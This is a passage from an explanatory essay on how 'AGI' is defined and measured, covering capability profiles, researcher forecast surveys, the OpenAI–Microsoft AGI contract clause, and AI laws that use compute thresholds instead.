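Prunty and colleagues didn't give the six real systems any workplace tasks, so they didn't test whether the profiles predict performance at work. They checked their method by simulating answers from 20 imaginary systems with known abilities, then estimating those abilities from the answers. The estimates mostly matched, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.92, but they used the same assumptions to create the answers as to analyse them. They say that the suitability scores can help a company decide what to try first, but are not probabilities of success.

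They also suggest that the profiles might fail because employees described what a job requires of a person, and a machine may do the same job in another way. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and practised skills, while AI often succeeds at coding by matching statistical patterns. If that is right, economic capability in programming is already at least partly separate from human-like cognition. To test the profiles, researchers would have to give many systems the same real tasks and see whether a cognitive profile predicted the results better than an average score.

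The study gives some reason to doubt that assessing systems for each activity would change which one a company chooses. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, so a company that looked only at overall ability would have chosen it too.

### Why test scores rise together

This finding extends beyond six systems. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor, similar to the *g* factor in people, accounted for much of this pattern. An earlier analysis by Burnell and three colleagues, of 29 models and 27 tasks, found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Neither result supports the idea that each ability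 develops separately.

Models' scores on economic tasks have risen along with their scores on cognitive tests. OpenAI's successive models improved steadily on GDPval, and GPT-5's total on the cognitive profile by Hendrycks and colleagues was about twice GPT-4's. This counts against Kanan's view that progress towards economic automation doesn't bring a human-like mind any closer, because companies seem to have made some progress towards both with the same models.

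But scores can rise together without depending on each other. Taller children tend to have larger vocabularies because they tend to be older. Computing power may similarly be a common cause of higher scores on different tests. Consistent with this, Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher general scores.

Brain injuries show that abilities found together in healthy people can exist separately. Musser notes that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. He also reports Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated. If Agüera y Arcas is right, it would be harder for a language model than for a person to have one without the other.

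Correlated abilities also don't necessarily reach the human level at the same time. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but still none for storing memories. The two analyses also covered only language models, which developers train in similar ways. A sample that included chess engines such as Stockfish would show weaker correlations.

The evidence is compatible with measuring economic capability and human-like cognition separately, even though it counts against the idea that they develop separately. A company that improves its models for office work will probably improve most of their cognitive abilities too, but the models may be good enough for that work years before the last of those abilities reaches the human level.

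### From capability to economic effect

A system that can do a piece of work may still have little effect on how much work gets done. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise to match, so the gain to users may have been even smaller than the rise in releases.

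One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose it makes up 36% of the work of a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while testing, review and deciding what to build take as long as before. Each release then takes 77% of the original time, so a team can produce 30% more of them. These proportions are invented to fit the result, and programmers may also have written more code for each release. But the example shows how a large speedup in one task can lead to a modest increase in finished software.

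People may also avoid a capable system because they can't tell when it will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a system's knowledge to a bridge. The pillars are problems the system has the answer to, and the longer the gap between two pillars, the less reliable the system is in the middle.

Suppose the gaps between a bridge's pillars alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across the bridge is over the long gaps, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Someone who can't see the pillars and won't accept a weighted average above 6 metres should refuse to cross, although the bridge seems safe judged by the 5-metre average. If they can see the pillars, they can use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

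Gans uses this to explain why benchmark averages can be a poor guide to whether people will adopt AI. The explanation applies only to benchmarks that give too little weight to a system's weak areas. A benchmark that sampled tasks as often as users meet them would give the equivalent of 6.8 metres. His other point, that users could get more economic value from the same system if it reliably flagged uncertain answers, doesn't depend on the benchmark.

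Getting systems to work together is a further obstacle. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that improvements in individual skill are not enough to transform the economy. In his summary of the essay, Imas, who directs DeepMind's research on the economics of AGI, writes that AI agents have improved exponentially while the broader economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged". He thinks this is partly because people look at single agents, when organisations are what compete.

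The essay distinguishes *competence*, or skill at tasks such as coding and mathematics, from *coordination*, or the ability of agents to work together. It predicts that the most visible changes will come from coordination. Companies stop growing partly because they become too hard to organise, an idea that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. If agents coordinated much better than people do, companies could grow much larger. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets.

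This matters for Drexler's services too, since a thousand excellent specialists that can't work together couldn't run a hospital. It also brings the economic and cognitive ideas of AGI closer together again, because coordinating with others involves negotiating and working out what they know, which Burnell and colleagues count as social cognition. Imas says that most benchmarks don't yet track coordination, so it is hard to tell how far current agents are from his threshold.

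AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* makes the stronger claim that reaching AGI, by any definition, would have no immediate consequences for businesses or governments, because industries need many further innovations before they can make good use of a new technology. People define AGI by a system's properties but care about it because of its expected effects, and the essay calls the link between the two "tenuous". On this view, we could recognize a system as transformative only long after its release.

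This argument predicts an economy that has hardly changed, but we would expect the same if AI were less capable than its test scores suggest. Output and wage figures can't distinguish slow adoption from weak capability. Telling them apart requires giving AI systems real work and checking the results, as the Remote Labor Index did.

### Did AGI arrive with GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI welcomed people to "the AGI era" when it introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Axios quoted the phrase in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to the AGI Society, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted his own claim on 6 September.

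Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester is almost as critical of Marcus. He helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but in this argument he used a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage count success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. If so, failing them wouldn't show that Astra is less general than a person.

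OpenAI had better evidence than Huang's post suggests. Besides its ARC-AGI-3 results, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, and took about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. The AGI Society lists lower scores for Astra on other tests of practical work, including 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

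These tests cover only some of what the definitions require. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems. He doubts there will ever be a single test for something general. The AGI Society compared Astra's results with many of the tests researchers have proposed. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which checks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain. The table below applies the same approach to the main definitions of AGI and related concepts.

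| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Untested | The published scores cover samples of computer work, not most of the economy |
| Nilsson: can do the jobs people do, including physical ones | Not met | His list includes cleaners and roofer's helpers, and Astra works through a computer |
| Togelius: about 90% of non-physical tasks, at a professional's speed, cost and quality | Untested | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench suggest a gap, but neither represents all such tasks |
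| Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI: a change comparable to the industrial revolution | Not met | Imas finds the broader economy almost unchanged |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's range of abilities | Untested | Their published profiles cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the median adult on all ten faculties | Untested | Some of the tests and the human sample don't exist yet |
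| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Untested | 62.7% or 99.9% on unfamiliar games, depending on the harness, but the games sample only a few skills |
| Morris and colleagues: Emerging AGI | Met | ChatGPT already had this rating in 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Untested | Nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults on an agreed list of tasks |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: an open-ended range of tasks | Met | By their account, language models achieved this by 2023 |
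| Turing's imitation game | Untested | The AGI Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models |

Astra meets only two of the definitions, and older chatbots met both, so meeting them is no reason to announce a new era in September 2026. It fails two others, which require physical work or a transformed economy. Astra is untested against the rest, including OpenAI's own definition, so Brockman's claim is more unsupported than false. Some of these remaining definitions would be easier to test than others, since Hendrycks and colleagues describe their tests in detail, while OpenAI's charter contains none.

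The researchers Musser interviewed disagree about Astra largely because they care about different things. Goertzel, who has been using it, says it works faster than he does, but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet. Even if both criticisms are right, working faster is worth money to Goertzel.

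Within days of the two claims, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and that Astra had translated it into a formal language and checked it. The AGI Society warns that when several systems together show a set of abilities, no single system necessarily has them all. The division of work may not matter to a customer who wants the proof, but anyone who cites the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI has to show that Astra could have produced it.

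## What finer terms do for forecasts and technical debate

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition, and so does any forecast of when AGI will arrive. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave dates 69 years apart for two events that sound almost the same.

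### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked 1,714 of them about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked 774 about the *full automation of labour* (FAOL), which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It told both groups to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service.

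The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

These dates come from averaging the respondents' forecasts, so they are not the typical researcher's best guess. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047. It would also be 50% that year if half the respondents had given HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half 10%, although nobody would have said 50%.

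Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. These judgements probably matter more for FAOL. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but the forecast date of 2116 was 93 years ahead. For those respondents, the date depends heavily on how the fitted curve continues after their last answer.

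The gap between the two dates appears in every round of the survey:

| Year of answers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the first date for full automation of labor (FAOL), 122 years away. The dates cited here for the latest survey round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

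Researchers gave the answers behind the 2042 date in December 2024, before GPT-5 or Astra existed, though AI Impacts didn't publish that round until September 2026. Only 10% of the people it invited replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team also thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

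### Possible causes of the gap

Jobs consist of tasks, so it seems that machines that can do every task can do every job. HLMI should therefore bring FAOL with it, or very nearly. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect AI to do everything better than humans and then have little effect for several generations.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the two questions, so these forecasts don't show any individual contradicting themselves. The same pair of forecasts from one person would be very strange, and many participants would presumably have noticed the problem if they had seen both questions together.

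Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities, including the order of the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Computing and mathematics was the most popular category, followed by the sciences. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all of them.

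Another result from the same survey fits this explanation. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. Yet they gave HLMI, which requires machines to beat people at *every* task, a 50% chance by 2047. These dates are inconsistent, because solving such a problem is one of those tasks. The difference is only three years, and only about 250 people considered each task, so it could be chance, but we would expect it if people give later dates when they have a specific hard case in mind.

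The instructions also differed, since only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Fear of a war might therefore have led a respondent to give FAOL a later date.

Some respondents may also have misread the question, thinking that "occupations" included physical work and "tasks" didn't, or that FAOL required employers to use the machines. The second misreading appears in the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, which describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question ruled this out.

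AI Impacts could test some of these explanations by asking a random group of respondents about HLMI after the questions about occupations. If their HLMI date moved most of the way towards the FAOL date, question order would explain most of the gap.

The form of a question also has a large effect, even when the definition stays the same. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, in 2057, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, in 2040. This can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the researchers used both forms for both questions and weighted them equally, but it does suggest that plans shouldn't rely on a date like 2047 being accurate to within a few years.

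### Which event is the forecast about?

It would be hard to confirm that HLMI had arrived, since nobody can test a machine on every task. Other forecasters have chosen events that are easier to check, or have at least said who would decide whether the event had happened.

Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, has two questions about AGI. The first is about "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a set of tests including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second is about the "first general AI system", which must pass a harder set that includes a longer Turing test and assembling a complicated model car. In July 2026, forecasters predicted August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second. Sarma and colleagues note that by 2025, forecasts based on thresholds like these had shortened from 50 years to about five, even when the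 thresholds required robotics.

A list of tests makes the outcome fairly clear, but the tests, such as assembling a model car, may not represent what people care about. The forecasting question can also stay open after a system becomes capable of passing, because someone has to run all the tests on it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, uses a definition much closer to paid work. Its panel of experts and skilled forecasters considered a commercially available AI system that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, judged by performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This definition specifies most of what OpenAI's charter leaves open. But the price limit is surprisingly generous. A system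 that cost $100 an hour to do the work of a $20-an-hour clerk would qualify, even though employers would have no financial reason to replace the clerk with it.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave 2050 as the date for this kind of AGI. That date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both views, and thought AGI equally likely to arrive before 2050 or between 2050 and 2100, would give it only a 40% chance by 2050. The date therefore isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 2042, the year when the chance reaches 50%.

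The institute also asks whether more than half the panel will *agree* that such a system exists, not whether one will exist. This avoids an argument about how to test thousands of tasks, but it produces a forecast of experts' opinions rather than of AI, and the two are easy to confuse. The institute once confused them itself, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its panel. It had reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, when the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say that the rapid scenario best matched events. If every expert had been certain that exactly 23% would say so, the chance of a majority saying so would have been zero. The institute corrected the report.

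The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, avoids the term "AGI" and starts its forecasts with an *automated coder*, meaning AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The group chose this milestone, which is much narrower than AGI, because automated coding could speed up the development of better AI. No public test for it exists, so outsiders would have to rely on what the companies disclosed.

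| Term | Event | How we would know it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | No agreed procedure |
| FAOL | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | No agreed procedure |
| Metaculus's two kinds of general AI | One system passes a list of tests | Somebody runs the tests |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | AI beats most professionals at most non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Over half of an expert panel agrees |
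| Automated coder | AI can replace an AI project's whole coding staff | Evidence from inside the company |

A poll with a much looser definition got very different answers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the poll, which the news site Cybernews conducted among 103 AI researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The two surveys asked different people at different times, with Astra's release in between, so the definition can't explain the whole difference. Still, someone who read only the headlines could conclude either that experts think AGI is 24 years away or that most of them expect it within five years.

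### Forecasts of particular changes

Finer terms are already useful in discussions of how far AI can do AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that AI at least "collaborates", the fourth level, in more than 90% of its research work, but Claude "led" only 26% of the work in August. Anyone who claimed that Claude was doing most of Anthropic's research would be right only if collaborating counted as doing the research, and the levels make it obvious which claim they should defend.

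The AI Futures Project's definition of an automated coder helps in a similar way, because it depends on whether a company could do without the people who decide what to build and check the results. By November 2026, Claude had written over 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its software, but people still had to do those tasks, and the last tenth of the code may be the hardest to automate.

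Naming specific events also lets us check forecasts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Forecasters would still have to agree on how often the AI must succeed, but by 2029 we should have a fair idea whether the extrapolations were right. The mathematics question in AI Impacts' survey is closer to being settled. About three years after the survey, OpenAI announced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. If the proof is correct, the survey's forecast of 27 years will look far too long. The forecasts for HLMI have had no comparable check.

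Separate terms for capability and economic effect let forecasters ask how one depends on the other. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI could complete years of research in days and act with the independence of a chief executive. They then predicted how employment would change under that scenario.

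In that scenario, the economists expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 61.9% to 59.3%. That would be the lowest for over fifty years, but more than half of adults would still be working or looking for work. An AI researcher who thinks the economists are wrong can now ask whether they underestimate the technology or expect companies to adopt it slowly. The researcher couldn't have told these two explanations apart from answers to a single question about when AGI will arrive.

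### Six traps for researchers

AGI is also a goal, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI researchers should replace it with several specific ones. The illusion of consensus is one of six "traps" that they think the pursuit of AGI makes worse. The other five are:

- *Supercharging bad science.* If the goal is vague, almost any result can look like progress towards it. It also becomes easy to use a word such as "imagination" for something a model does without showing that it resembles human imagination.
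- *Presuming value-neutrality.* Any definition of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence leaves this judgement unexamined.
- *Goal lottery.* Luck and money can decide what researchers work on. They give OpenAI's emphasis on economic value as an example of a goal that suits commercial incentives better than it suits science or society.
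- *Generality debt.* Researchers can rely on a tool's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality", including doing many kinds of task and doing well on data that the model never saw in training.
- *Normalised exclusion.* A single dominant goal can shut out other disciplines and communities that might have chosen differently.

They recommend *specificity* about goals, *pluralism* about which goals and methods are worthwhile, and a wider range of people to choose them.

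Specific goals would help with the first problem on this list. If a team says its system will book appointments with fewer than 1% errors, everyone can tell whether it has failed. But a precise goal can make the goal lottery worse, because it gives companies a score to compete over. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical of ARC-AGI for this reason, although its tests are much more exact than most definitions of AGI. This is presumably why they want pluralism as well as specific goals. They also suggest an even vaguer goal than AGI, "supporting and benefiting human beings", if researchers do need a shared one.

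They support their case mainly with examples and earlier criticism of machine learning. They say that all these problems exist across AI research, and argue only that pursuing AGI makes them worse. That is plausible, but they don't compare research groups that pursue AGI with similar groups that don't, so it is hard to tell how much would improve if researchers dropped the goal.

### Would better definitions solve the real problem?

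Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, and they attribute its many definitions to the weak link between what a system can do and its effects. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, whose explosion was an obvious milestone and which had immediate effects on the war. They expect AGI to have neither an obvious milestone nor immediate effects. If they are right, we could use a more precise definition to determine exactly when a system reached the threshold, but not why the threshold mattered.

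This is a good reason not to expect too much from a better definition of AGI, but it is less convincing as an objection to separate terms. If capability and effect are only loosely connected, there is more reason to name them separately and study the connection, as the survey of economists did. The connection may also be closer for some capabilities than for others. One malicious user could do serious harm with an AI that can break into power grids, whereas an AI that can do accounts will have a large economic effect only after thousands of firms change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defenders can use AI too, and that a capability isn't the same as the power to use it. People can debate these empirical questions without mentioning AGI.

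### The case for keeping a rough word

A vague word can still be useful if it gives people roughly the right idea. Saying that a company is trying to build AGI conveys its ambition in a few words, and a listener who needs more detail can ask. "Privacy" and "fairness" have no agreed definitions either. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the view that disagreement over privacy is healthy because it lets the idea adapt to new technology.

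Forecasts partly support this defence. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, the date for FAOL moved 48 years closer, and the Metaculus forecasts also moved closer. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the direction is much more reliable than any of the dates. A minister can use any of these definitions, or the word "AGI" with no definition, to find out whether researchers expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. Finding out whether a ten-year training scheme will finish in time requires a more exact question.

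Replacing terms also makes it harder to compare forecasts over time. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI has serious problems, but keeping it has allowed researchers to compare answers over eight years. If they had improved the wording every time, nobody could tell whether the answers changed because opinions had changed or because the question had.

New terms can also become as confusing as "AGI". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a 2019 survey, uses "HLMI" for *human-level* machine intelligence. Its definition requires machines to be collectively better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the other survey's definition of "HLMI" requires them to be better than human workers at every task. Readers could easily miss this difference because both surveys use the same abbreviation.

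"Superintelligence" may be losing its usefulness in the same way. Toner recommended the term for AI far beyond today's because no existing system came close. But in the Cybernews poll, about 6% of researchers said that superintelligence already existed, although the definition required it to considerably exceed the best human experts in a wide range of fields. That is only about six people, and a few of them may have been careless. More worryingly, 26% said that AI capable of *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system helps to create a better version of itself, already existed, slightly more than said so of AGI. The term sounds much more specific than "AGI", but it could seem to cover both an AI that writes some of its successor's code and one that designs its successor alone.

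### Has anyone measured an improvement?

Nobody appears to have measured whether finer terms lead to better debates about AI. AI Impacts' surveys show that wording changes people's answers, but not which wording produces more accurate ones. Sarma and colleagues say the field has no resolved AGI forecasts that could settle that question.

Some evidence suggests that a shared definition alone isn't enough to make forecasts agree. Respondents to the 2023 survey all saw the same definition of HLMI, but their dates varied widely. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Some of that 44% may have been close to the middle, but others probably didn't know how much their colleagues disagreed with them. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same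 organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

An experiment could easily test whether finer terms help researchers understand each other. Pairs of researchers could discuss the future of AI for an hour, half the pairs using the word "AGI" and the other half a list of specific milestones. Each person would then write down what they thought their partner believed, and the partner would mark it for accuracy.

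## What finer terms do for contracts, law and public policy

If a contract uses the arrival of AGI to decide who may sell a product and who owes whom money, the companies need to agree on what AGI means, even if researchers still don't. Microsoft and OpenAI made such a deal in 2019 and changed its terms several times before apparently abandoning the idea in 2026.

### The AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. These terms suited a non-profit whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone. They also meant that Microsoft could lose access to the technology just as it became most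 valuable, through a decision made by OpenAI, which stood to gain from it.

OpenAI and Microsoft used two different ideas of AGI from the start. OpenAI's announcement described AGI in terms of cognitive ability, as a system that could reach world-expert level in a field of study and master "more fields than any one human". The contract used the charter's definition, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract became public only as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Anyone who had relied on the announcement would have expected a different event to end Microsoft's licence.

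*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about a later agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft made in 2023. Under that agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold made business sense, because the investors could expect their full return before OpenAI took anything away from them, but it has very little to do with intelligence.

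Even the profit test was less exact than it looks. It reportedly depended on whether OpenAI's systems *could* generate the profits, so the companies might have ended up arguing over a forecast. The test is also easy to misstate. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives it as $100 billion in revenue, which a company with $110 billion in costs could reach while losing money.

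*OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* explains that OpenAI had an obvious reason to declare AGI early, while Microsoft had one to delay that declaration. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it didn't finish by the end of the year. According to The Decoder, the AGI clause was a major sticking point in the negotiations.

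Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts now had to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year, verification in 2028 instead of 2032 would save OpenAI $20 billion.

Independent experts would have had less reason to favour either company, but they would still have needed a test. The announcement didn't describe one or say who would choose the experts. Experts applying the charter's wording could have disagreed just because some counted working hours and others counted wages, as in the ten-worker economy. In February 2026 the companies announced that the definition and the process were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

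One term of the October agreement relied on computing power, which is easier to measure than AGI. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies could calculate a model's computing power before the model existed, but no expert panel could judge that early whether it was AGI.

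On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. They inferred this, since the announcement doesn't mention AGI, but comparing the two sets of terms mostly supports their conclusion.

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
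|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property | Until AGI | Ended |
| Exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the service developers use to build on its models | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
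| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The possible exception is access to research methods, where the end date could still depend on AGI.

### Did the definition kill the clause?

The history of the clause is good evidence that "AGI" makes a poor trigger for payments. The companies had expert lawyers, seven years and billions of dollars at stake. They replaced the board's judgement with a profit threshold and a panel, and finally with dates.

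But Microsoft and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to change the deal. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud companies, and already had agreements with Amazon and Google, as Foley notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk’s Showdown with Sam Altman* (2026) reports that people expected OpenAI to go public that year, and new shareholders would presumably want to know when the payments to Microsoft would stop. Observer adds that the amendment weakened one of Musk's claims just as his trial began. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would benefit from OpenAI's growth even without exclusive rights. The companies might have made the same changes even if everyone had agreed on what AGI meant.

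A more exact term would have helped the panel, but it might not have kept the clause in the contract. Experts could test a system against a dated list of tasks, but they would still have had to choose which tasks to sample, and with billions of dollars at stake, each company would have had reason to challenge that choice. A fixed calendar date costs less to apply, and nobody can dispute whether it has passed.

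However, the original deal was also meant to keep AGI out of one company's commercial control, and a licence that runs to 2032 whatever OpenAI builds doesn't do that. The new terms are clearer partly because the companies gave up on that difficult aim.

The court could resolve Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI without defining AGI. Musk wanted more than $150 billion in damages and a legal determination of whether OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, were approaching AGI, which is an even vaguer standard than reaching it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case". According to The Information, she said the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and she barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected the lawsuit in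 May.

OpenAI announced "the AGI era" four months after the amendment. The announcement was marketing and had no contractual effect under the April terms. A formal declaration of AGI under the October terms could have started the process of ending OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

### What laws and safety policies use instead

Governments and AI companies already attach consequences to what AI can do, but they rarely use the term "AGI". Instead, they measure computing power, consider how people use a system, or specify a type of harm.

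The European Union's AI Act regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is based on breadth, not on comparison with people or the share of paid work a model can do, so the chatbots of 2023 already qualified. Models with "systemic risk" face stricter duties. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Other duties depend on use, so a system that sorts job applications counts as high-risk even if the model inside it is simple.

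California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the European figure. Its stricter duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish how they deal with *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets the largest developers. The dollar amounts in these laws measure the size of a company or the damage from an accident rather than how much work an AI system can do, so they are not economic definitions of AI.

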